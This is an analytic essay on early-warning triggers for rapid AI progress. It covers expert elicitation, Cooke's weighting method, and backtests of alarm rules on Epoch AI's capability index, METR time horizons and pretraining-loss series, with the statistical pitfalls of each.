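Surveys can also lean toward a low answer. For its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic asked 16 staff whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May, sets out why METR thought this survey provided little evidence:

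- The lowest answer on offer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 1% and someone who thought it was 49% would have answered identically.
- The survey opened by stating that it would help to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".
- Five people gave higher answers. Anthropic followed up with them, but not with those whose answers implied low risk.

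After the follow-ups, Anthropic reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the follow-ups, though it read only summaries. It agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests. It recommended that future surveys include more participants, use neutral wording and let people answer with any percentage.

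Outside software, experts have overestimated how much AI would help. In a trial by the nonprofit Active Site, 153 novices attempted laboratory work needed to reconstruct a virus, some with AI and some with only the internet. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 77 forecasters predicted a median success rate of 27% for the novices with AI. The actual rate was 5.2%, slightly below the 6.6% for those without it. Virologists were furthest off, with a median prediction of 40%. Forecasters have thus tended to underestimate how well AI does on tests and overestimate how much it helps people, so applying the same correction for "pessimism about AI" to every elicited weight would make some of them worse.

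### Weighting the experts by a test

Since experts differ so much in accuracy, a panel might give more influence to the better ones. Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, set out a method for this, which he called the classical model, in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*. Experts first answer test questions, known as seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. Their scores then determine their influence, in place of the votes by colleagues that the volcanologists used at Campi Flegrei.

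For each seed question, an expert gives three numbers that the expert thinks the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These numbers divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert is perfectly calibrated, the true answers should fall into the bins in the proportions 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%, so the expected counts for ten questions are 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5.

The calibration score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, match the expected counts at least as badly as this expert did. To calculate it, the analyst takes each bin that isn't empty and multiplies the actual count by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the actual count to the expected count. The analyst then doubles the sum and compares it with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

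Calibration alone would reward experts who gave very wide ranges, so Cooke added an information score, which compares the expert's distribution with an even spread over the plausible range. For each bin, the analyst multiplies the expert's probability by the logarithm of the ratio of that probability to the bin's share of the range, and adds the results across bins. The total is higher when the expert's ranges are narrower.

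Suppose three experts each forecast ten AI test scores on a scale from 0 to 100. For simplicity, each expert uses the same width for all ten ranges, and every range is centred on 50.

| | Low to high value | True answers in the four bins | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 20 to 80 | 0, 5, 4, 1 | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 22% |
| Expert 2 | 35 to 65 | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 78% |
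| Expert 3 | 40 to 60 | 0, 2, 4, 4 | 0.006 | 1.15 | 0.007 | 0% |

Expert 3 is the most precise, but four of the ten answers were above Expert 3's high value, which should happen about once in twenty questions. The analyst sets a minimum calibration score, here 0.05, and gives no weight to anyone below it. Experts 1 and 2 are equally well calibrated, but Expert 2 gets more weight because Expert 2 is more precise.

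The panel then estimates the quantities of interest, such as an indicator's hit rate. If the three experts estimate 20%, 30% and 90%, the plain average is 47% and the weighted average is 28%. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, the weighting lowers the likelihood ratio for an alarm from 4.7 to 2.8.

Good seed questions for an AI panel would resemble the questions about the index as closely as possible. Candidates include:

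- the slope of the ECI over the coming year, or the AI-led share of research in Anthropic's next measurement;
- the results of trials that researchers have finished but not yet published, such as a new experiment on developers' productivity;
- company records, such as the growth of research compute, that only the analyst has seen;
- obscure details of how much earlier tools, such as software for designing chips, sped up the work of engineers.

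Parry and colleagues did something close to this in the laboratory study. They scored their forecasters on 12 questions with known answers and picked the best 15, of whom 10 were superforecasters and 5 were biosecurity experts. The median probability given to a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 was 0.3% in the full group and 0.18% among the best 15. The difference is small given that the middle half of all the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%.

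The calibration score is difficult to apply to AI questions because it assumes that the answers are independent. With ten questions, an expert can score 0.68 if one answer is above the expert's high value, but about 0.30 if two are, 0.06 if three are and 0.006 if four are. If one new training method raises four test scores at once, an expert who failed to foresee it can lose all influence because of a single mistake. The four AI results in the 2022 tournament were surprises of this kind. Spreading the questions over several years and different subjects, such as revenue, compute and trial results, would reduce the problem.

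### Does the skill transfer?

The main objection to Cooke's model is that someone who forecasts next year's test scores well may know nothing special about an intelligence explosion. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on automated forecasting, notes that exceptional forecasting ability in one domain does not necessarily carry over to another. An explosion would also break the trend, whereas most seed questions reward people for extending trends. Cooke's model would give identical weights to two experts who both extended the ECI trend correctly for five years, even if one expected an explosion in the sixth and the other thought it impossible.

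In the available data, forecasters' test scores gave almost no help in deciding whose view of the long run to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, in the 2022 tournament, the correlations between accuracy on short-run questions and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero. In the 2025 survey that Epoch AI analysed, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected them later.

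*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends regular forecasting tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, partly because knowing who predicts near-term progress best should help in weighting longer-range forecasts. The strongest argument for weighting forecasts this way is that the alternatives (equal weights, seniority and votes by colleagues) have no better record of predicting intelligence explosions. Tournaments can also expose overconfidence, which comes from habit as well as from gaps in knowledge. If only half of an expert's 90% ranges contain the true answer on familiar questions, there is little reason to trust a narrow range from that expert on an unfamiliar one.

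The reply is convincing for some of the numbers in an index. A false-alarm rate depends on how indicators behave in ordinary years, which is close to what the seed questions test, so Cooke's weights should improve estimates of it. For hit rates, answers to the seed questions can justify distrusting an expert's precision, but they can't settle whether an explosion is possible or what it would look like. In METR's 2025 pilot, superforecasters gave a threefold acceleration an 8% chance. Their record of forecasting AI test results is a reason to suspect that this is too low, but it doesn't show by how much.

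## What happens when triggers are run over the 2019–2026 record?

Designers can also backtest a trigger, which means running it over past data to see when it would have fired. No intelligence explosion happened between 2019 and 2026, so a backtest over those years can't measure a hit rate, but it can show how often the trigger fires and what sets it off.

### How far back the data go

The main indicators have records of very different lengths, and the public got to see most of them only recently.

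| Series | First model or reading | First published |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | GPT-2, 2019 | March 2025 |
| ECI | December 2021 in the longest edition, 2023 in the current one | 2025 |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | GPT-3.5, 2022 | November 2026 |
| Anthropic's pretraining loss | Claude 1, 2023 | December 2026 |
| AI-led share of research at Anthropic | February 2026 | September 2026 |

The time horizon data go back furthest but include few early models. In the copy that Epoch AI published with its analysis, GPT-2 has a time horizon of about two seconds, and GPT-3, from May 2020, has one of nine seconds. The next model is GPT-4, from March 2023, at over five minutes. The last is Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, at nearly five hours.

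The longest edition of the ECI covers 149 models, of which 17 set a new record when they came out. Five of those records date from the first 15 months, up to GPT-4. None came in the following 11 months, and then 12 came in less than two years. The earliest scores are very rough because few of today's benchmarks existed then. Google's GLaM, the best model of December 2021, scores 109, with an interval from 89 to 116. Epoch AI advises caution with any ECI score from before 2023.

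The loss series measure something simpler, namely how well a model predicts the next word. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, researchers give the model a piece of text, look up the probability it assigned to the word (strictly, the token) that actually came next, and take the negative natural logarithm. They repeat this for every word and average the results. A model that always gave the right word a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69. OpenAI uses a fixed set of text from its own codebase that it kept out of training. Anthropic uses different data and units, so people can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights.

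The AI-led share has only two widely reported readings, under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August, so a trigger that compares this year with earlier years can't use it. A fixed threshold, such as 10%, would have fired between the two readings, but outsiders would have learned of it only when Anthropic published both in September. Anthropic expects the numbers to shift if companies coordinate to slow down, so a future fall in the share could reflect a change of policy rather than a limit on what AI can do.

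### Replaying the past without hindsight

A fair backtest puts the analyst in the position of someone who doesn't know what happens next:

1. The analyst writes down the rule and its threshold before looking at the results.
2. The analyst picks a date and hides all later data.
3. The analyst runs the rule on what remains and notes whether it fires.
4. The analyst moves the date forward, lets in the new data and runs the rule again.

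Statisticians call this an expanding window because the data available to the rule grow at each step. It prevents the rule from using later data, such as models from 2025, to detect a change in April 2024.

Hiding later models isn't enough, though, because organisations also revise the scores of old ones. The test should use the right data vintage, meaning the dataset as it stood on the date in question. The revisions can be large. When METR moved to a bigger set of tasks in January 2026, it re-estimated the models it could still run. METR (2026) reports these changes:

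| Model | Old time horizon | New time horizon | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

Estimates for older models fell and those for newer ones rose, so the trend became steeper although no model had changed. From the first GPT-4 to GPT-5, the time horizon grew 26-fold on the old figures and 61-fold on the new ones. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, but it still prefers the new set. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* attributes another correction, made in March 2026, to a mistake in the statistical fitting.

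ECI scores also change, because Epoch AI estimates the scores of all models together and a new benchmark or model can change an old score. Only two models are held fixed, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In the December 2025 edition, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scores 132.3 and sets a record by 4 points in May 2024. The summer 2026 edition splits this model into a May version, which scores 127.2 and doesn't set a record, and a September version, which scores 132.7. Epoch AI has since changed its statistical method too. Barry writes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the new method's estimates of uncertainty are better justified.

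Nobody can run a fully fair backtest for 2023 or 2024, because neither the ECI nor the time horizon metric existed yet, so there are no estimates from those years to use. The best substitute is to leave out later models but use later estimates of the earlier ones. Economists call this a pseudo-real-time test, and it tends to make the trigger look better than it would have in real time.

### Epoch AI's search for a break

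Epoch AI looked for an acceleration with full hindsight. In its first analysis, it took the 17 record-setting models and tried 5,000 possible dates for a change of pace. For each date, it fitted two straight lines that met there, and it chose the date with the smallest squared errors, April 8, 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 afterwards, 1.85 times as fast.

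Two lines will always fit better than one, so Epoch AI also compared the fits using AIC and BIC, two standard scores that penalise each additional parameter. Both favoured the break, by a factor of about 13 on AIC and 6 on BIC. Epoch AI then repeated the analysis on 2,000 random resamples of the record-setting models, and two lines scored better in 90% of them on AIC and about 80% on BIC. An acceleration is therefore likely, but its size and date are less certain. The 90% interval is 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date.

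The same method applied to METR's time horizon gave a 40% acceleration in October 2024. That is only weak confirmation, because the two indicators overlap and mostly cover the same models.

The dates only roughly fit Epoch AI's explanation, the rise of reasoning models. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, five months after the estimated break in the ECI and just outside the estimate's interval. The method may partly explain the gap, because it fits two lines that have to meet, which can make a sudden jump in September look like a gradual climb that began in the spring.

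Epoch AI's second analysis, from April 2026, didn't have this limitation. It compared eight curves, from the slowest growth to the fastest:

- a single straight line;
- two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, which don't have to meet;
- a line with at most one bend;
- a line that steepens very slowly, with the logarithm of time;
- a quadratic curve;
- a power law;
- an exponential curve;
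- a hyperbola, y = a + b/(t₀ − t), which shoots up to infinity at the date t₀.

The hyperbola is the closest of these to what people usually mean by an intelligence explosion. If it had clearly predicted the data better than the others, that would have been alarming.

Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted data not used to fit them, using an expanding window. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024, measured the errors over the following months, then added one more model and repeated the process. It chose in advance to use errors over the next six months as the main test. The general conclusions held across four ways of preparing the data, such as including only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases of three companies.

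| Metric | What it covers | Sign of acceleration? |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | Many benchmarks | Yes |
| Time horizon (logarithm) | Mostly software tasks | Yes |
| Combined mathematics index | Several mathematics benchmarks | Yes |
| WeirdML index | Unusual machine-learning problems, with five attempts and no outside tools | No |

The pair of separate lines did best overall on the first three metrics. But several of the faster-than-linear curves also did well on individual metrics, so Epoch AI couldn't determine how growth was changing. The pair of lines also depends on knowing that reasoning models will be a separate category, information that no trigger could have used at the time.

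On WeirdML, a single straight line gave the best predictions. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't aimed their reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions, and adds that WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real break could have gone unnoticed. The other three metrics focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works best, so the acceleration of 2024 may have been much weaker in other areas.

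The newer edition of the ECI shows much the same pattern. Since September 2024, the record score among reasoning models has risen linearly by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models.

### A worked backtest

Epoch AI looked for the best description of the whole period. We used the December 2025 edition of its published table to calculate when an alarm would have gone off. The rules and dates below are ours, not Epoch AI's. At each step, we excluded later models. Growth in the time horizon means growth in its logarithm.

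| Rule | Fires when | First alarm on the ECI | First alarm on the time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year rule | The record grew at least 1.5 times as fast over the last year as over the two years before | December 17, 2024 | March 14, 2023 |
| Six-month rule | The record grew at least twice as fast over the last six months as over the year before | September 12, 2024 | March 14, 2023 |
| Surprise rule | A new record is more than two standard errors above a straight line through all earlier records (at least five) | Never | November 24, 2025 |

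On the ECI, the one-year rule compares the record's rise over the past year with its average annual rise over the two years before that. When OpenAI released o1 on December 17, 2024, it raised the record to 142.3, up 16.5 points from the 125.8 held by GPT-4 a year earlier. Over the previous two years, the record had risen from 109.0 to 125.8, an average of 8.4 points a year. Dividing 16.5 by 8.4 gives 1.96, which is high enough to set off the alarm.

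The date of the alarm owes a lot to luck, even though it looks like a detection of the reasoning models. The rule needs three years of data and the table starts on December 8, 2021, so the rule could not have fired before December 8, 2024. It fired nine days later. The result also depends on the weakest scores in the table. If the best model of December 2021 had scored 100, which is well within its interval, instead of 109, the ratio would have been 1.28 and the rule would not have fired.

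With a threshold of 2 instead of 1.5, the alarm starts on January 28, 2025, and stops for good on September 12, 2025, a year after the first reasoning models came out. The ratio rises on January 28 because the start of the comparison period has moved past the release of a slightly better model in January 2022, not because a new model set a record that day. With the threshold of 1.5, the alarm lasts until December 17, 2025, when the ratio falls overnight from 1.97 to 0.99. By then o1 is a year old, so its gains have moved from the recent period into the baseline. A rule of this kind stops signalling even if the faster pace continues, because that pace becomes part of the baseline.

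The six-month rule fires on the ECI on September 12, 2024, the day OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. It would have fired two days later even without them. On September 14, 18 months after GPT-4's release, the large jump that GPT-4 had caused dropped out of the baseline. This left a year in which the record had barely moved, and almost any progress looks fast compared with that. For the same reason, the rule fires on the time horizon for a second time on September 14.

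With the threshold lowered to 1.5, the six-month rule also fires on the ECI in July 2023, after GPT-4, and on May 24, 2024, because of Gemini 1.5 Pro. The second alarm depends on the score that Epoch AI later revised, and it disappears if the May version is scored at 127 instead of 132.

On the time horizon, the first two rules both fire at the release of GPT-4, because METR has no record-setting model between GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in 2023. The one-year rule never fires again in this table, and its highest later reading is 1.17, in April 2025. The baseline includes GPT-4's very large jump, which makes the following years look ordinary, including the period in which Epoch AI found a 40% acceleration.

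The surprise rule, which resembles the simplest control chart, never fires on the ECI because the early scores are so scattered. o1 scored 6 points above the line when it came out, but the standard error was nearly 5 points, so the rule would have fired only for a model more than 9 points above the line. On the time horizon, the rule fires once, for Claude Opus 4.5. METR's original interval for that model ran from under two hours to over twenty. With METR's revised figures, which cover only some of the record-setting models, Opus 4.5 is less than one standard error above the line and the rule doesn't fire.

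Three reasonable rules applied to two well-known series first raise an alarm in March 2023, September 2024, December 2024, November 2025 or never, depending on the rule and series. Someone could easily pick a trigger that catches the reasoning models or one that ignores them, whichever they wanted.

### Was the 2024 alarm a false alarm?

Two of the rules fire on the ECI in late 2024, and progress did speed up around then. Whether this counts as a success depends on which event the index is supposed to predict.

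If the event is an intelligence explosion, the alarm was false, or at best too early to score. If the event is a doubling of progress caused by AI itself, as in Anthropic's threshold, the alarm was also false, because analysts attribute the acceleration to a new training method that human researchers developed. If the event is any large acceleration at the frontier, whatever the cause, the alarm was correct.

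The choice changes the sign of the weight. The one-year rule could run on the ECI for about one year of this record and raised one alarm. Suppose an analyst starts with flat priors for both rates, each with a mean of 50%.

| Event the index should predict | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Log weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | 50% | 67% | 0.75 | −0.29 |
| Any large acceleration | 67% | 50% | 1.33 | +0.29 |

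One year of data should change beliefs only slightly, and these weights are small. But the same alarm lowers the weight under one definition and raises it by the same amount under the other. The weight in the second row is also too high, because the ECI is partly being tested against itself.

A designer could try to rule out the 2024 alarm by adding a condition about the cause, as Anthropic does. That condition needs a second indicator, such as the share of research led by AI, because a new method would bend a capability curve the same way whether people or AI invented it. No company published such an indicator for 2024, so people can only infer that AI played little part then. The inference is reasonable, because the models of the time seem too weak to have done much.

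### When the indicators disagree

Pretraining loss might seem a good candidate for the second indicator, because it is a separate measurement from the benchmark scores. In 2024 and early 2025 the two came apart completely. Kaplan placed OpenAI's models on AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, next to the losses that OpenAI had published. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures:

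| Model | Released | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | About 0.88 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | About 0.90 | 149 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points in eleven months while the loss stayed between 0.902 and 0.904. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its October 2024 update (often called 3.6) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly identical losses, but they score 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss in the table but scores well below o3.

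Kaplan concludes that a given loss implies a rough minimum for a model's capabilities but no maximum. A company can greatly improve the same pretrained model with reinforcement learning. A limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. It could also lead companies to use smaller pretrained models with more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers potentially less safe.

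A trigger on loss would therefore not have fired in 2024, but it would have fired in 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two lines to OpenAI's series and found a break in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast. This means that the probability OpenAI's models assigned to the correct next word, as a geometric average, grew by about 2% a year and then by about 17% a year. If the loss had followed the fitted lines exactly, both the one-year rule and the six-month rule would have fired about a month after the break.

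This alarm looks more serious because reinforcement learning can't explain it, but other things can. The test text comes from OpenAI's code, so a model that trained on more code would do better on it without being much better in general. Raschka mentions the proportion of code in the training data as one of the unglamorous choices that still improve pretraining. Larger training runs could also account for some of the fall in losses, and he would like to see the losses plotted against training compute, which would show how much. We can't separate these causes from AI's contribution to the research using dates alone.

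The ECI showed no matching change in early 2026, and Epoch AI's trend for reasoning models stayed linear through the summer. The ECI had accelerated in 2024 and the other indicator accelerated in 2026, so an index that weighted them equally would have given a weak warning both times. Requiring both to fire would have avoided an alarm in 2024, but a designer who chose that rule now would be relying on knowledge of how the two curves turned out.

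Measurements of real work differ even more from benchmark trends. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from the ECI with data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. The comparison uses an 80% success rate, which is stricter than METR's usual 50%. For the best models of September 2026, the extrapolation gives a time horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam reports that this is 133 times OpenAI's own estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies estimates of about 12 and 9 minutes.

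Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation did. Some of the gap may be due to the tasks, an objection that Naam considers. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while employees ask for vague or even impossible things. The 26.7 hours is also a reconstruction from the ECI, not a METR measurement. Even so, if the internal series is closer to what limits AI research, a trigger on benchmark scores may fire long before AI can do much of that research on its own.

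### The latest capability data

The time horizon was becoming hard to measure by early 2026. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. The dataset had only 19 software tasks that would take a person more than 8 hours, and the model could solve 14 of them at least some of the time. METR now labels any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. Near the limit of what the tasks can measure, a trigger can mistake one lucky success on a long task for an acceleration, or miss a real acceleration because there are no harder tasks to reveal it.

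The time-horizon scale itself may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI than shorter ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

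In Epoch AI's table, the record rose from 5 to 30 minutes between March 2023 and October 2024, almost entirely within the easy stretch. Some of the growth behind the six-month rule's second alarm may therefore come from the scale. But the acceleration that Epoch AI dates to October 2024 begins roughly where the easy stretch ends, so it could be larger than 40% on a corrected scale.

The growth rate is more robust under another kind of check. METR treats the time a task takes people as known, even when few people tried it or none succeeded. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for this uncertainty in several ways. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the time horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That favours triggers based on growth over triggers that fire at a fixed length, such as 40 hours. ErnestScribbler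 couldn't test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could bias the doubling time too.

METR responded to the ceiling with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented results for public models in November. Newsroom America's summary, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker on tasks that require judgement than on coding. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers considered useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

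Designing evaluations is AI research, and it is close to the top of the ladder that CSET's workshop report describes. An index made only of coding and mathematics scores would miss both this weakness and its disappearance, and the disappearance may be more important to catch.

The ECI has again begun to rise faster than its trend. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. Public scores may also lag behind the best unreleased models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) identifies three unreleased models on Anthropic's charts, from August, September and November. The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher capability score than Fable 5.2.

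We also ran the one-year rule on these newer scores ourselves. The current edition of the ECI leaves out models from before 2023, so the rule can't be applied to 2024. It has a usable baseline only from March 2026, when its three-year window reaches back to GPT-4. It fires immediately, stops in mid-April and stays off through the summer.

The trigger fires again with Fable 5.2. The record rose by 23.7 points in a year, compared with 12.1 points a year over the two years before, a ratio of 1.97. This assumes that Epoch AI's change of method left the scale roughly unchanged. The ratio for o1 in December 2024 was almost the same, at 1.96, though analysts attribute that acceleration to a new training method, while METR guesses that AI itself is behind most of the recent one at Anthropic.

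## What can a backtest on this record not show?

Backtests are most useful for ruling triggers out. They can show that a trigger is noisy, as when lowering the six-month rule's threshold to 1.5 added alarms in July 2023 and May 2024. They can show how late a trigger fires, as when the one-year rule fired on the ECI eight months after Epoch AI's estimated break. They can also show that an alarm depends on one dataset. The May 2024 alarm disappeared when Epoch AI rescored a single model.

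Passing a backtest is much weaker evidence than failing one. A trigger can pass because its designer already knew what had happened or tried many other triggers first, or because the measurements are distorted.

### Indicators chosen afterwards

Neither the ECI nor the time horizon existed in 2024, so a government that wanted a warning then would have had to choose among the individual measurements available. It might reasonably have chosen the size of the largest models, a figure that leading companies later stopped publishing.

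Hiding later data from the trigger doesn't remove this advantage, because the choice of indicator already depends on later knowledge. People now run backtests on the ECI because it turned out to be useful.

Researchers also cannot fully reconstruct what an older indicator would have shown. In its January 2026 revision, METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had previously measured. Some of the rest were no longer available, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed significant changes to the software that lets models use tools.

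The remedy is to start a dated record now, with a published list of indicators and an archived copy of every edition. Dated forecasts also help, because they record what the forecaster expected at the time. In January 2026, Cotra published a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year. By early March, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, and she wrote that her forecasts for software engineering felt much too conservative. But a record that starts in 2026 will take years to become useful, and it can't show how well anyone would have chosen indicators in 2019.

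### Choosing the best of many rules

Suppose a worthless trigger fires once, at a random moment in an eight-year record. It has a 25% chance of landing in any given two-year window, so it may well appear to have detected something. If a designer tests 20 such triggers and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one fires in the window is 1 − 0.75²⁰, or 99.7%. Requiring an alarm in the right quarter lowers each trigger's chance to 1 in 32, but the chance that at least one of the 20 succeeds is still 47%.

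Real triggers overlap because they use the same data. If 20 triggers behave like four independent ones, the chance that at least one succeeds by luck in the two-year window falls to 68%. But designers usually try more triggers than they report, which raises that chance, since every new threshold, time window or edition of the data is another attempt.

A success is still some evidence that a trigger is good. Suppose one of the 20 triggers is good and has a 90% chance of firing in the window, while the other 19 are bad and have a 25% chance each. On average, 4.75 of the bad triggers will fire in the window, so a trigger that fires has about a 16% chance of being the good one, up from 5%.

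Investors have the same problem when they test trading strategies on past prices. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues calculated in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014) that, with five years of data, trying about 45 independent versions of a worthless strategy is enough to expect one to look good by luck on a standard measure of return relative to risk.

Designers can reduce the problem by reporting every rule they tried and by testing the chosen rule on data they haven't used. Finding such data is difficult because the public capability record has only one well-established break, and designers already know its date. Epoch AI's comparison of growth curves tested each curve on later data, but several curves remained plausible.

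*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis from 2026, had the same difficulty with METR's task results. It fitted four curves that described the past about equally well. They gave these dates for when AI would have a 50% chance of completing much longer tasks:

| Growth of the time horizon | One-month tasks (95% interval) | 125-year tasks (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
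| Steady exponential | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic on a logarithmic scale | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law on a logarithmic scale | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

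A reader from METR objected that the analysis left out models from before 2024, which some of the four curves might fit badly. Adding METR's older data produced a visible bend that no single smooth curve fit well, but it still wasn't enough to distinguish between the four.

The reanalysis also included a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date, as a runaway explosion might. The data barely moved the estimated date from the prior, so they don't contain the information a designer would need to backtest an explosion trigger.

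### Looking back from known speed-ups

Designers might instead start from accelerations they know about, such as OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in 2025, and look for what changed beforehand. Suppose they find four speed-ups among 40 company-years (each is one company observed for one year), and internal inference rose before three of the four, or 75%. The chance that a rise precedes a speed-up also depends on how often internal inference rose in ordinary company-years. If it rose in 24 of those 36, only 3 of 27 rises (11%) preceded a speed-up, barely above the 10% rate for company-years in general.

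This mistake is called the prosecutor's fallacy. A prosecutor makes it by arguing that a defendant who matches the evidence is probably guilty, since few innocent people would match it.

Choosing cases this way can also inflate the 75%. Ecologists look for warning signs before a lake or a fish stock collapses, such as larger and slower fluctuations, and often test these signs on historical collapses. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) demonstrates the problem with simulated systems that collapsed purely by chance, without any gradual loss of stability to detect. Among the runs that collapsed, common warning signs gave false positives unusually often, because a run that happens to drift toward collapse can look much like one that is losing stability.

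A company might release three unusually good models in a row by luck. Researchers would notice the streak and study the company as a case of acceleration, and any indicator based on test scores would seem to have predicted it. To avoid this, they should include every leading company and every period, whether or not progress seemed to accelerate. That still leaves few cases, and those from companies that copy one another's methods aren't independent.

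### A ruler with uneven marks

To say that progress has doubled, we need a scale on which equal steps mean equal gains. Temperature has such a scale, since a rise from 20°C to 30°C is the same size as a rise from 30°C to 40°C. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that AI does not. A higher test score usually means a better model, but we can't infer how much better from the size of the gap.

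The choice of scale can determine whether a trigger fires. Suppose the time horizon doubles every six months. On a logarithmic scale, growth is steady, so the one-year rule gives a ratio of 1 and never fires. In minutes, the gain over the last year is always 6.4 times the average annual gain over the two years before, so the rule always fires. Lewis points out that METR's estimates were 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. Measured in minutes, this update was a larger advance than all previous progress in AI. That seems absurd, but it doesn't prove that the logarithmic scale is right.

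The ECI's scale depends on the assumption that a model's score on each benchmark follows an S-shaped curve as capability rises. Epoch AI can shift and stretch this curve but not otherwise reshape it. On the standard curve, a rise in score from 27% to 50% represents one unit of capability, and a rise from 50% to 88% represents two. On a straight line, the second rise would represent only 1.65 times as much capability as the first. Lewis notes that a straight line with a floor and ceiling fits the benchmark data about as well.

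He worries more that researchers design benchmarks to suit the models of the day. The 2024 break roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, but also with many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 onward separated strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks did. The ECI is meant to correct for this, but the correction depends on the assumed curves. If the correction fails, steady progress could look like an acceleration.

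METR's set of tasks may have a similar flaw, because it combines a group of very short tasks with a group of longer ones. A small improvement in reliability makes more difference on a long task. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 61% chance of completing 50 steps, compared with 36% for a model that gets each step right 98% of the time. Lewis observes that growth in the time horizon speeds up at about the point where models have no very short tasks left to solve. The ECI and the time horizon could therefore show the same false acceleration, so their agreement would not confirm that an acceleration was real.

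WeirdML is a single benchmark and showed no acceleration, which fits this explanation. But Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive. He would have found the same pattern if models had really accelerated and the ECI had corrected properly for the sharper benchmarks.

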